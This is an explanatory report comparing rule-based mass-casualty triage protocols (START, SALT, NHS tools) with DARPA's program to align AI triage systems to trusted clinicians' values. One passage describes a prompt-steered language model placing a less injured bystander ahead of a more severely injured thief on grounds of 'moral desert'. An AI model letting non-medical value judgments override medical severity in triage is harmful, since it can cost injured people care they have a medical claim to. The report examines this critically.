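# Rule-based triage protocols and learned value alignment in mass-casualty decisions

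## What mass-casualty triage decides, and two ways to automate it

A mass-casualty incident is an event with more casualties than the available responders and equipment can treat at once. Triage means sorting those casualties by priority for treatment or transport. Responders commonly use a protocol, which is a published, fixed sequence of questions that assigns each casualty a category. A computer can follow the same sequence. Since 2023 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has backed another way to automate triage. Its contractors measure how a trusted clinician makes contested choices, then tune a system to choose the same way.

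A mass-casualty incident is one in which the injured need more care than local services can provide, regardless of how many are injured. *Enhancing global disaster preparedness* (Khorram-Manesh, Taskiran Eskici and Gray, 2025) distinguishes it from a multiple-casualty incident, which local services can still manage. Thirty victims may overwhelm a town with four ambulances but only strain one with sixteen.

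The shortage also changes an ambulance crew's aim from the best outcome for the patient in front of it to the best outcome for the greatest number. *Mass Casualty Triage* (Lerner, Schwartz, Coule and colleagues, 2008) describes this aim and presents SALT, a triage protocol intended as a US national guideline. The World Medical Association (2023) makes a similar distinction in its statement on public health emergencies. Doctors ordinarily put the patient with the greatest need first, provided treatment can help. When needs overwhelm supply, they also weigh how likely each patient is to respond, and in extreme conditions they may leave some people untreated so that others live.

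Treating the worst injured first is the natural rule in a quiet emergency department, but it can be a bad rule at a crash site. Suppose one casualty needs three responders for half an hour and will probably die anyway, while the same three could stop the bleeding of four others in that time. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* (2023) states that the worst-first rule saves fewer lives when resources are scarce, and that priority should then go to less critical patients with better chances of survival.

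### The triage categories

Most US protocols sort casualties into four or five colour-coded groups. The definitions below come from the Model Uniform Core Criteria, 24 requirements that an expert group wrote for all such protocols. FICEMS, a federal committee on emergency medical services, recommended the criteria to state and local ambulance services in *National Implementation of the Model Uniform Core Criteria* (2014). These definitions depend on four signs: the casualty obeys commands or moves purposefully, has a pulse at the wrist or another peripheral point, is not struggling to breathe, and has no life-threatening external bleeding.

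| Category | Colour | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Red | At least one sign is missing, and the casualty is likely to survive with the resources available |
| Delayed | Yellow | All four signs are present, and the injuries are more than minor |
| Minimal, or minor | Green | All four signs are present, and the injuries are minor |
| Expectant | Grey | At least one sign is missing, and the casualty is unlikely to survive with the resources available |
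| Dead | Black | The casualty does not breathe after one attempt to open the airway (for a child, responders may also give two rescue breaths) |

Responders treat or move the immediate group first, then the delayed, then the minimal. Expectant casualties get care as resources allow. START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) dates from 1983 and is still the most widely used protocol in the United States. It has no grey category and puts the expectant and the dead together under black. SALT (Sort, Assess, Lifesaving interventions, Treatment/Transport) puts them in separate categories.

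Two casualties with identical wounds can be tagged differently, one immediate (red) and the other expectant (grey), because the expectant category rests on a forecast of survival that depends on how many ambulances and surgeons are available. Lerner and colleagues wanted responders to find grey casualties easily and reassess them often, so that a grey casualty can become red when more help arrives. They also expected some first responders to find the judgement too hard. Those responders may tag such a casualty immediate and leave the decision to someone with more training.

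### Three questions inside one decision

Putting one casualty ahead of another involves three separate questions: how badly each casualty is hurt (severity), how much treatment would help given what is available (benefit), and who goes first when two casualties have equal claims (precedence). Much of the dispute over automation comes from treating these questions as one.

Researchers can check afterwards how severely a patient was injured. They summarize the findings from hospital scans and surgery as an Injury Severity Score, and a score above 15 conventionally marks major trauma.

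Benefit is harder to check, since nobody sees what would have happened to the same casualty without the operation, so researchers have to compare outcomes across many similar patients. It is still a question of fact, and a more severe injury doesn't always mean a greater benefit from treatment. A hospital triage nurse interviewed for *Fair prioritization of casualties in disaster triage* (2021) gave the example of a city without a neurosurgeon, where rushing a casualty in for brain surgery does no good, however severe the injury.

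Precedence is a different kind of decision. If two casualties have the same wounds and the same chance of survival, and there is only one stretcher, no later scan or survival table will show which of them should have had it. Some of the staff in those interviews would draw lots or go by order of arrival, partly to keep their own feelings and other people's recommendations out of the decision. Ethicists call such a factor a tiebreaker, meaning one that decides only when no other relevant difference remains. *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting* (2023) cites a survey of 26 US state guidelines from the COVID-19 pandemic, about half of which contained a tiebreaker. Proposed tiebreakers included age, health-worker status, place in the queue and a lottery.

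The public does not agree on these either. In the studies that *Public voices on tie-breaking criteria and underlying values in COVID-19 triage protocols* (2023) reviews, some people preferred a queue to a lottery, while others thought a queue unfair because well-off patients tend to reach the front. Some would flip a coin, but only as a last resort. These people were considering intensive-care beds and had more time to deliberate than responders at a train derailment, but more time would not obviously settle a disagreement about fairness.

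Lerner and colleagues acknowledge that SALT, like most protocols for the first sorting, does not rank casualties within a category, although some clearly need treatment sooner than others. Better forecasts could settle part of this order without a value judgment, because, as *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm* points out, chances of survival can vary widely within a single category. Precedence is the order that remains to be decided among casualties who cannot be separated by severity or expected benefit.

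People can disagree about whether two claims are equal. Someone who thinks blame matters will not think an attacker and a victim with the same wounds have equal claims. In its disaster statement (1994, revised 2017), the World Medical Association (WMA) told doctors to consider only medical status and predicted response to treatment, which ruled out blame and every other non-medical criterion. The WMA withdrew that text in October 2023. Its current wording is slightly looser, requiring triage to be based "principally" on factors relevant to a person's health.

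### How researchers count triage errors

To count errors, a study needs a reference standard for the correct category, which may be the consensus of an expert panel, an injury score, or the treatment a casualty later turned out to need. Under-triage means giving a casualty a lower priority than the reference standard does, and over-triage means giving a higher one. Many studies simplify this and measure only how well the method separates the severely injured from everyone else. In those studies, sensitivity is the share of severely injured people whom the method marks as severe, and specificity is the share of the others whom it leaves unmarked.

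Suppose an incident has 100 casualties, of whom 20 are severely injured. A responder tags 40 people red, including 16 of the 20 who are severely injured.

- Sensitivity is 16 out of 20, or 80%.
- Under-triage is the remaining 4 out of 20, or 20%.
- Specificity is 56 out of 80, or 70%, because 56 of the 80 less injured people did not get a red tag.
- Over-triage is the remaining 24 out of 80, or 30%.

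"Over-triage" has a second common definition. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* uses the one above, which divides by everyone who was not severely injured. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* divides instead by everyone the method marked as severe. By that definition, the responder's over-triage is 24 out of 40, or 60%, for the same tags. There is a practical reason to use the second definition, since a hospital often cannot count all the lightly injured people for whom nobody considered calling a trauma team. Some studies of mass-casualty protocols divide by the total number of casualties.

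The over-triage rate also depends on the choice of denominator in data from real patients. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* (2026) covers 2,508 patients at one trauma centre, 384 of them with an Injury Severity Score above 15. Of those 384, 340 met the criteria for calling a trauma team, so sensitivity was 88.5% and under-triage 11.5%. Another 1,462 patients met the criteria without being severely injured. Over-triage was therefore 81% of patients who met the criteria, or 69% of patients without a severe injury. Both are far above the 35% that the American College of Surgeons recommends, which *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit* (2026) treats as a share of patients without a severe injury. The college recommends 5% for under-triage.

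Reducing either error increases the other. The Norwegian criteria include a group of "patient factors" that cannot trigger a team call on their own. If they could, under-triage would fall to 2.9%. A team would be called for another 33 severely injured patients, but also for another 223 who were not severely injured. On an ordinary day that may be acceptable, since an unnecessary call mostly wastes staff time. In a mass-casualty incident, a patient unnecessarily tagged red takes someone else's place. Frykberg, cited by Lerner and colleagues, synthesized the evidence and found a nearly linear relation between over-triage and poor patient outcomes in such incidents.

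All of these measures require a correct answer to compare decisions against. Studies can usually establish one for severity and can try to establish one for benefit from treatment. But sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated for a choice between two casualties with equal claims, because that choice has no correct answer. Even for the ordinary triage categories, Lerner and colleagues found no accepted measure of a correct decision and called on the field to agree on one.

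### Rules fixed in advance, or one person's values

One approach is to settle the rules before anybody is hurt. The SALT committee began with nine existing protocols, assigned at least two members to review the evidence on each, and debated the components one by one until it reached consensus. It found no protocol with enough validation to adopt unchanged. The resulting protocol is a short list of questions that any responder can learn and anyone can read. Later criteria listed by FICEMS simplify the initial assessment further, requiring yes-or-no questions with no counting of vital signs and no diagnostic equipment. Such a protocol is easy to automate once the questions are answered, because the same answers always produce the same category. The committee also made value judgments on everyone's behalf when it set the rules, most visibly in deciding to have an expectant category.

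The other approach is to have a system decide as a particular trusted person would. Researchers give that person probes, which are short scenarios with a forced choice. They use the answers to measure the person's value attributes, which are tendencies in how someone makes contested decisions, such as favouring victims over attackers. (DARPA's program papers call these key decision-maker attributes, or KDMAs.) The person's attribute values, or the spread of values across a group of trusted people, become the alignment target. An aligned system is one that developers have tuned to such a target, and an alignment score measures how closely a system's choices match the target.

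Several of these systems use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It writes an answer by making such predictions repeatedly, starting from a prompt, which is the text a user or developer gives it. Describing a value in the prompt can change the model's answer.

*ALIGN* (2025), a software system for steering models by prompt, illustrates the effect with a case in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief more seriously. With no value specified, the model treats the thief first because of the injuries. With a prompt calling for high "moral desert", it treats the other person first and cites that person's greater moral merit. The value here overrode medical severity rather than breaking a tie, which the World Medical Association's old rule forbade. Prompts do not always work as intended,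 however. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), a study of emergency triage, found that GPT-5.4 followed the priorities in its prompt closely, while the smaller GPT-5-mini's decisions barely changed even when the prompt changed a great deal.

### Why DARPA proposed the second approach

DARPA announced the program behind this work, In the Moment (ITM), in March 2022. Developers normally test an AI system against answers that people already agree on, known as ground truth. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), Matt Turek, the program's manager, argued that this method fails where trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists, which he believed was true of some triage decisions. Turek also rejected building one fixed set of risk values into the software, because a commander's priorities change from one situation to the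 next. Fixed values might suit a self-driving car, since the rules of the road stay the same.

The proposed substitute came from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, and there is no known true edge to compare their lines with. Evaluators therefore check whether the software's line falls within the range of the radiologists' lines. ITM would evaluate decisions in the same way, by checking whether a system's attributes fall within the range found among trusted people.

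DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the full call for proposals, describes two eventual uses. In one, soldiers with little medical training rely on a system that models a group of expert triage decision-makers. In the other, developers tune a system to the senior surgeon who commands a field hospital. That surgeon would probably be accountable for the system's decisions, and so would have reason to want it to decide as the surgeon would. In both uses, the system acts without a human checking each decision, so the program defines trust as willingness to delegate a decision without making it again oneself. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, contrasts this focus on human attributes with the usual reliance on error rates. The program planned to show triage professionals unlabeled decisions from an aligned system, an unaligned system and a human, and ask which decision-maker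 they would delegate to.

DARPA had chosen its research teams by June 2023, when its *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) described a first phase on triage in small military units and a second on mass-casualty events. The current program page uses grander language about aligning "super intelligence" to individual humans, but the question is still whether alignment makes people more willing to delegate.

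DARPA excluded research on sensing and perception, so the program never covered using a camera or pulse monitor to judge how badly someone is hurt. In answers to questions from prospective contractors, DARPA (2025) repeated that it was interested in decisions where experts often disagree, not in training AI to carry out a task competently.

That starting point is imprecise. DARPA's call defines difficult decisions by uncertainty and time pressure as well as conflicting values, and experts can disagree because of any of these. Two surgeons who disagree about whether the thief should wait are disagreeing about values, but if they disagree about whether a casualty will live another hour, they are disagreeing about a fact, and an hour later at least one of them may turn out to have been wrong. The claim that no right answer exists fits only the disagreement about values.

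## How START and SALT sort casualties

Staff at Hoag Hospital and the Newport Beach Fire Department in California wrote START in 1983. A national committee published SALT in 2008. Both rely on signs that a responder can check in seconds without equipment. The main difference is that SALT also requires the responder to judge whether a casualty is likely to survive with the help available now.

### START

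START's goal is to find people who could die within an hour without treatment, according to Duarte Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*. A responder looks for trouble with breathing, circulation and mental state, and should need less than a minute per casualty. The steps are:

1. **Can the casualty walk?** If yes, tag minor (green). Responders usually begin by calling on everyone who can walk to move to a set place.
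2. **Is the casualty breathing?** If not, open the airway. If breathing starts, tag immediate (red). If it doesn't, tag black.
3. **Is the breathing rate above 30 a minute?** If yes, tag immediate (red).
4. **Is the radial pulse, at the wrist, missing?** If yes, tag immediate (red). In the original version, the test is whether capillary refill takes more than two seconds.
5. **Can the casualty follow simple commands?** If not, tag immediate (red). If yes, tag delayed (yellow).

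The responder stops at the first answer that settles the category, and so does not take the pulse of a casualty breathing 34 times a minute. Trainees remember the last three steps as "30, 2, can do".

To test capillary refill, a responder presses on a fingernail and times how long the colour takes to return. The test is impossible in the dark and unreliable when the casualty is cold or has touched chemicals that narrow or widen the blood vessels. According to *Mass Casualty Triage*, some protocols have dropped it for these reasons. The version of START that uses the pulse instead is properly called modified START, but Khorram-Manesh, Nordling and colleagues (2021), in *A translational triage research development tool*, found that authors often call it just "START".

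Anyone who automates START has to settle details such as whether a patient taking exactly 30 breaths a minute is red or yellow. In *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2020), two clinicians applied START to the hospital records of 105 patients after a 2018 earthquake in Taiwan. The researchers replaced the pulse check with a systolic blood pressure above 80, and replaced simple commands with a score above 13 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a 15-point measure of consciousness. They also required fewer than 30 breaths a minute for a yellow tag, so a patient taking exactly 30 would be red in their version but could be yellow in the usual one.

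START is meant for people over eight (Bazyar, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2022, *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents*). A children's variant, JumpSTART, tags a child red for a breathing rate below 15 or above 45 breaths per minute. If a child has a pulse but isn't breathing, the responder gives five rescue breaths before resorting to a black tag.

### SALT

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) paid for the SALT project. Professional bodies for emergency physicians, trauma surgeons, paramedics and ambulance officials chose most of the committee, which worked through conference calls and two in-person meetings. The committee had little research from real disasters, so it relied heavily on studies of ordinary trauma patients, and on its own opinion where evidence was lacking. Two large studies, one of them covering 29,573 patients, suggested that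 checking whether patients could follow commands was enough to identify those who needed urgent help. Crews could use this check instead of the full Glasgow Coma Scale, which they find cumbersome at a major incident.

The procedure has a sorting stage before anyone examines an individual:

1. **Sort the whole group by voice.** The responder tells everyone who can walk to go to a set place, then asks the rest to wave. People who lie still or have an obvious threat to life, such as uncontrolled bleeding, come first for assessment. People who wave or move purposefully come second, and walkers third.
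2. **Give quick lifesaving treatment.** The responder controls major bleeding, opens the airway, releases air trapped under pressure in the chest, or injects an antidote. A child who isn't breathing may also get two rescue breaths. The responder gives only treatments that are fast, within the responder's training, and possible with supplies at hand.
3. **Is the casualty breathing?** If not, tag dead (black).
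4. **Check four signs.** The casualty obeys commands or moves purposefully, has a peripheral pulse, is not in respiratory distress, and has no major bleeding that is still uncontrolled.
5. **If all four signs are present, are the injuries only minor?** If yes, tag minimal (green). If not, tag delayed (yellow).
6. **If any sign is missing, is the casualty likely to survive given current resources?** If yes, tag immediate (red). If not, tag expectant (grey).

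The committee borrowed the request to wave from another protocol, MASS (Move, Assess, Sort, Send). The request separates people who can't walk but are alert, such as someone with a broken leg, from people who can't respond at all. Critics had complained that people who can walk may still have serious injuries, so SALT assesses walkers last but doesn't tag them green just because they can walk. Giving walkers somewhere to go may stop them from filling the nearest hospital before the badly injured arrive.

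SALT has no numerical thresholds. In START the responder counts breaths, while in SALT the responder judges whether the casualty is in distress. SALT uses grey for expectant casualties because blue, which a few older protocols used, could also mean that someone needed decontamination.

*Comparative Analysis of META and SALT Disaster Triage* (Tiyawat, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the American College of Emergency Physicians, the American Trauma Society and the trauma committee of the American College of Surgeons support SALT. Mayo Clinic's one-page chart, *SALT Mass Casualty Triage*, describes SALT as START's replacement, though many US agencies still use START.

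### Five casualties at a military base

Suppose an attack at a military base leaves five people hurt. One medic reaches them, and ambulances are scarce. Only C can walk.

- **A**, the suspected attacker, is taking 34 breaths a minute, has a pulse and obeys commands.
- **B** is taking 24 breaths a minute, has no radial pulse, does not respond and has a devastating head wound.
- **C** has an arm wound that is bleeding heavily.
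- **D**, a soldier from the medic's own unit, breathes only after the medic opens the airway.
- **E** has a broken thigh and is otherwise stable.

| Casualty | START | SALT | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Immediate (red) | Immediate (red) | START: more than 30 breaths a minute. SALT: in respiratory distress, likely to survive |
| **B** | **Immediate (red)** | **Expectant (grey)** | START: no radial pulse. SALT: no pulse or response, and unlikely to survive with the help available |
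| **C** | **Minor (green)** | **Delayed (yellow)** | START: can walk. SALT: all four signs present once a tourniquet stops the bleeding, but the injury is more than minor |
| D | Immediate (red) | Immediate (red) | START: breathes only with the airway opened. SALT: does not obey commands, likely to survive |
| E | Delayed (yellow) | Delayed (yellow) | Both: cannot walk, no sign of immediate danger |

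START categorizes B at the pulse check, and the head wound does not affect the result. Its black category nominally includes expectant casualties, but it is limited to people who aren't breathing, so B cannot be placed there.

START classifies C after one question. A human medic would presumably put a tourniquet on the arm regardless of the flowchart, but a program that received only the answer "can walk" would return green. SALT does better if the medic spots the bleeding, because obvious heavy bleeding puts C in the first group for assessment. If C walks off with the others before anyone notices, C waits with the third group. If the tourniquet fails, C becomes red.

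START and SALT might not agree on A, although the table shows the same tag for both. START tags A red because 34 breaths a minute is above its cutoff of 30. SALT has no cutoff for breathing rate, so a medic who attributed A's fast breathing to fear or exertion could find all four signs present and tag A yellow.

### The forecast that SALT leaves to the responder

*Development and validation of SALT Triage method* (Mehralian, Pazokian and colleagues, 2023) identifies two subjective steps in SALT: distinguishing minor injuries from more serious ones (green from yellow), and people likely to survive from those who aren't (red from grey). B's category depends on the red-or-grey decision, where a mistake could be fatal.

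The SALT committee deliberately left that decision open. According to *Mass Casualty Triage*, the definition of "expectant" should vary with resources and with the responder's training and comfort with using the category. So two medics with the same ambulances could tag B differently and both be following SALT.

SALT is harder to automate than START. A program can run START from a handful of observations, but for SALT it also needs a survival forecast, which a human must enter or a developer must supply through another rule or a statistical model.

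Mehralian and colleagues tried the further rule by adding a list of fatal injuries, reviewed by 25 experts, to the SALT flowchart. For example, a responder using their version tags a casualty grey for full-thickness burns over 80% of the body, or for a brain injury with agonal breathing, the irregular gasping of someone close to death. B has a brain injury but is breathing 24 times a minute. Unless those breaths are gasps, B does not meet the grey criterion and goes back to red.

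So a more precise rule changes B's category even though B's condition is the same. The list also contains almost nothing about resources, so a medic with one ambulance and a medic with twenty would give B the same tag. This makes the protocol more consistent but removes much of the flexibility that the SALT committee wanted from the grey category.

### England's two newer protocols

England's National Health Service (NHS) has also replaced its older protocols. NHS England's *Major incident triage tools*, a 2023 letter to hospital chief executives, introduced two new ones and set a deadline of 30 June 2024 for full adoption. One reason for the change was evidence that the old protocols were poor at identifying patients who needed lifesaving treatment. Another was the bombing of Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017, which killed 22 people. The public inquiry heard evidence about a "care gap", the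 time casualties wait for clinical help to reach them. Slides by Cowburn, a doctor who worked on both new protocols, classify 20 of the 22 victims' injuries as unsurvivable and record a debate about the other two.

Ten Second Triage is for whoever gets there first, including police officers and firefighters. It began in London's Metropolitan Police, according to the emergency-medicine blog St Emlyn's. The responder doesn't count breaths or take a pulse. The steps in NHS England's *Ten Second Triage tool* lead to priority 1 (red), priority 2 (yellow) or priority 3 (green):

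1. **Walking?** If yes, priority 3.
2. **Severe bleeding?** If yes, apply pressure, a tourniquet or packing, and assign priority 1.
3. **Talking?** If yes, check the front and back for a penetrating injury. Assign priority 1 if there is one and priority 2 if there isn't.
4. **Breathing?** For a casualty who isn't talking, open the airway. If the casualty is breathing, use the recovery position and assign priority 1. If not, attempt resuscitation if resources allow.

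A police officer using this protocol never declares anyone dead. Casualties who aren't breathing get a silver label, and only NHS clinicians use black labels, according to the NFCC's fire service guidance, *Carry out triage*.

Those clinicians use the more detailed Major Incident Triage Tool. The steps on the chart, NHS England's *NHS Major Incident Triage Tool (MITT)* (2023), are:

1. **Catastrophic bleeding?** If yes, treat it and assign priority 1.
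2. **Walking?** If yes, priority 3.
3. **Breathing, with the airway opened if necessary?** If not, dead. For children under 12, clinicians may first try five rescue breaths after submersion, immersion or smoke inhalation.
4. **Responds to voice?** If not, priority 1.
5. **Over two years old?** If not, priority 1.
6. **Breathing rate between 12 and 23?** If not, priority 1.
7. **Heart rate of 100 or more?** If yes, priority 1. If not, priority 2.

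The Major Incident Triage Tool has much tighter breathing limits than START. An adult who cannot walk and takes 26 breaths a minute, but has nothing else wrong, is yellow under START and red under the tool. Researchers used statistical analysis of adult trauma patients to find the limits that best identified who needed lifesaving treatment.

At the military base, C's priority depends on the order of the questions. The clinicians' tool checks for catastrophic bleeding before walking and makes C priority 1, while Ten Second Triage checks walking first and makes C priority 3. However, as *Post-rescue Deconfliction* explains, Ten Second Triage treats a walking casualty who already has a limb tourniquet as severely bleeding and raises them to priority 1. C could therefore move from priority 3 (green) to priority 1 (red) after a bystander applies a tourniquet, even though the tourniquet has made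 C safer.

B is priority 1 under both English protocols because neither has an expectant category. A is priority 1 under the clinicians' tool because of A's breathing rate. Under Ten Second Triage, the responder doesn't count breaths, so A's priority depends on whether A has a penetrating injury.

### The values in the rules

None of these protocols has a step marked "ethics", but each contains decisions about whose interests matter and which mistakes are acceptable.

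According to Khorram-Manesh and colleagues, the utilitarian aim of doing the most good for the greatest number has been part of mass-casualty triage since the First World War. SALT applies this aim explicitly through its expectant category. Of the seven protocols that Khorram-Manesh and colleagues compared in detail, only SALT requires responders to judge whether a casualty is likely to survive given current resources.

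Under START, anyone who is breathing remains eligible for treatment, and the tags are the same whether there are four ambulances or forty. This is closer than SALT's approach to the principle of equality that *Emergency department triage* describes, under which everyone should have an equal chance of care, however many resources their treatment takes. Many people would find that more humane than a grey tag, but at the military base, B's red tag puts B in competition with A and D for transport, even if B has almost no chance of surviving the journey.

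All these protocols are impartial. Khorram-Manesh and colleagues define fairness in triage as assessing patients by vital signs or type of injury, without regard to gender, nationality, religion or other personal characteristics. None of the steps above depends on who the casualty is, what the casualty did, or whether the responder knows them.

Their definition also rules out discrimination by age, but the Major Incident Triage Tool automatically gives children under two the highest priority. The developers' main reason was medical, since trauma records showed higher mortality and a greater need for lifesaving treatment at that age. They also thought assessing very young children would be difficult and distressing, and they wanted to spare responders the decision. They accepted some over-triage in return because they expected few such children to be present. The rule therefore combines a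 medical prediction with a judgment about what to ask of responders under stress.

The SALT committee accepted a similar trade-off. It knew that some deaf people, very young children and people with mental disabilities would not respond to shouted instructions and would wrongly be assessed first. It accepted these errors because it expected few of them, and perhaps also because the opposite error, leaving an unconscious person until last, would be much worse.

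### One ambulance place for A and D

Suppose the medic has tagged everyone and one ambulance place is left. START tags A, B and D as immediate, while SALT tags only A and D. Neither protocol ranks casualties within a category, and the SALT committee thought whom to transport first needed more work before it could recommend anything.

More medical information might distinguish A from D. One may be deteriorating faster, or may have an injury that the nearest hospital can't treat. The Sacco Triage Method, one of the nine protocols that the SALT committee reviewed, uses a proprietary computer algorithm to give each casualty a numerical priority score based on vital signs and available resources. Two casualties who are both red under START could get different scores, which would give the medic a medical reason to choose between them. But their scores could also be equal, or so close that the difference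 means little.

Order of assessment doesn't seem to offer a neutral way to decide whether A or D gets the ambulance. SALT's voice commands would lead the medic to D before A, because D lies still while A can wave, so a first-come, first-served rule would give D the ambulance. But SALT puts motionless people first so that responders can find those who need a quick intervention, and D has already had one, so it would be odd to treat that order as a claim to transport. START gives no order for assessing people who can't walk, so the same rule would favour whichever of the two the medic happened to reach first.

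If A and D have equal medical claims, the remaining differences are that A is the suspected attacker and D serves with the medic. Neither START nor SALT uses these facts to assign a triage category, but neither prevents the medic from using them to decide who goes in the ambulance. The medic could send D out of loyalty or toss a coin, and either choice would comply with both protocols.

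## How accurate the protocols are

*METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021) pooled 32 studies and found that people using START put about 73% of casualties in the correct category. *Accuracy of prehospital triage systems for mass casualty incidents* (Marcussen, Bräuner and colleagues, 2022) pooled hospital trauma records, in which START gave a red tag to only 44% to 58% of the patients who had needed a lifesaving treatment. Both results are hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted as correct.

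### Choosing a reference standard

Organisers of triage exercises usually write each case and its correct category in advance. If they take the categories from the protocol's own flowchart, a high score shows only that people followed the flowchart, which may itself be wrong.

To calculate the Injury Severity Score, coders rate the worst injury in each of six body regions and add the squares of the three highest ratings, for a total between 1 and 75. In *Does START triage work?*, Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009) considered defining a red patient by a cutoff of 16 but rejected it because they saw no clear reason to think that a patient with a score of 16 needs any hospital care that a patient with a score of 15 does not.

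Many researchers prefer a list of lifesaving treatments, such as a blood transfusion, a chest drain or help with breathing. Anyone who received one within a time limit counts as red. This is closer to what triage is for, but the time limit ranges from one to twelve hours, and the decision to treat may depend on the doctor and how busy the hospital is. Marcussen and colleagues also point out that some lists include correcting blood sugar, which they consider irrelevant at best in a mass-casualty incident.

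Death is easy to record but a poor guide to who needed help first. Judging tags by who died makes a red tag look like a mistake when prompt surgery saved the patient. It also implies that a patient nobody could have saved should have been tagged red, although SALT would rightly tag that patient grey.

Casualty E at the military base shows how much the choice matters. E has a broken thigh, and both START and SALT tag E yellow. Suppose surgeons repair the thigh ten hours after E reaches hospital. E stays for three days, with normal breathing, blood pressure and consciousness throughout.

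| Reference standard | E's "correct" category | E's yellow tag is |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn's: red for a listed treatment within six hours, not counting most orthopaedic surgery; yellow for a stay of at least 24 hours | Yellow | Correct |
| Bhalla's: red for any surgery within 12 hours | Red | Under-triage |
| Revised Trauma Score: breathing rate, blood pressure and consciousness only | Green | Over-triage |

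The second standard comes from a small comparison of START and SALT, *Simple Triage Algorithm and Rapid Treatment and Sort, Assess, Lifesaving, Interventions, Treatment* (Bhalla, Frey and colleagues, 2015).

Tiyawat and colleagues saw the same effect in 3,097 patients at a trauma centre in Milwaukee. They tested SALT and META, a protocol that Spanish ambulance doctors use, against both the Revised Trauma Score and Lerner's 2015 consensus criteria. Lerner had earlier called on the field to agree on a measure. The table gives each protocol's sensitivity for two categories.

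| Protocol and category | Against the Revised Trauma Score | Against the consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| SALT, immediate | 94.9% | 68.6% |
| META, immediate | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| SALT, delayed | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| META, delayed | 28.9% | 61.4% |

Judged against the Revised Trauma Score and the consensus criteria, SALT is better than META at finding immediate patients by one standard and worse by the other. The results differ more for delayed patients because the score classes 82% of these patients as minimal, while the consensus criteria class 84% of them as delayed. Working from records, the researchers placed no patients in SALT's minimal category, so SALT's classifications could rarely match the score's.

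The protocols can also rank differently when they are judged by how well they predict death. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a German guideline (Suda, Franke and colleagues, 2025), lists results for the Modified Physiological Triage Tool. Among military trauma patients, the tool identified 69.9% of those who needed a lifesaving treatment, more than any of the five other protocols tested. In another study, of British patients aged 16 to 64, researchers used the area under the curve to measure how well the tool's categories predicted death. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher priority than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The tool scored 0.46 and START scored 0.80. Some of the difference between the studies may come from their different patients, but a hospital's choice of protocol would probably depend on which study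 it used.

### What the pooled studies found

*METASTART* covers studies, mostly without random assignment, in which people of many backgrounds used START. They put 73% of casualties in the correct category, gave 14% too high a priority and gave 10% too low a priority. The paper concludes that START is not accurate enough to be a reliable disaster triage tool, but that other protocols might be no better.

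Results vary so much between studies that the average is a weak guide to any one incident. The share of casualties placed in the correct category ranged from 27% to 99%. *Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment (START) algorithm for triage after a disaster* (Saeed and Clarke, 2022) summarizes the range for red casualties alone as 40% to 95%. Some of the variation must come from the people and the test conditions. In one exercise that Suda and colleagues include, ambulance staff got 47% of cases right unaided and 90% with a memory card.

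Marcussen and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that largely avoid this problem. In nearly all of them, researchers took the vital signs in a trauma register and worked out which tag a protocol would give. The results therefore roughly estimate how a computer would do if it followed START without error. All 12 studies used lifesaving treatments as the standard and compared patients tagged red with everyone else.

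START still missed about half the red patients, and the true share may be higher. Nearly all the studies assumed that no patient could walk. In a real incident, someone with internal bleeding who can still walk gets a green tag at START's first question, so nobody checks the pulse or breathing that would have revealed the danger. The registers also didn't record whether patients had a pulse at the wrist, so researchers substituted a blood pressure cutoff, which varied from 80 to 110. Some studies dropped almost half their patients because of incomplete records. Marcussen and colleagues judged all 12 studies to be at risk of bias.

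Estimates of START's accuracy can differ widely even when they come from the same register. In a study of 127,233 patients from the main British trauma register, START identified 28.8% of those who needed a lifesaving treatment. A later study of the same register, covering several of the same years, found 53.7% for patients under 65 and 45.9% for older patients. The studies that Marcussen and colleagues reviewed did not all use the same list of treatments.

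The same Danish group then reviewed exercises with live actors, in *Accuracy of triage systems for mass casualty incidents in live simulations* (2023). The group found 15 studies, nine of them testing START and three testing SALT, but the studies differed too much for the planned comparison of the protocols' accuracy. Researchers had set the correct categories in six different ways, and in seven studies the authors had decided them themselves. Organisers also told participants each actor's pulse and breathing rate, so participants didn't have to measure them, which probably makes the more complicated protocols look better than they are.

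### START applied to 100 casualties

Marcussen and colleagues compared protocols in pairs, using only studies that tested both, so they have three estimates of START's accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 casualties, 20 of whom need immediate care, START would identify 57.8% of the 20 by the first estimate, or about 12, and miss about 8. Its specificity in that estimate is 93.6%, so it would wrongly tag 6.4% of the other 80 people red, or about 5.

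| START compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found | Missed | Wrongly tagged red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage Sieve (5 studies) | 57.8% | 93.6% | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| CareFlight (6 studies) | 55.8% | 94.9% | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Military Sieve (4 studies) | 43.9% | 91.2% | 9 | 11 | 7 |

The 8 people missed in the top row are 40% of those who need immediate care but only 8% of all casualties. The 10% under-triage rate in *METASTART* is less reassuring than it seems, partly because it is also a share of all casualties, including the many lightly injured people who could not be under-triaged.

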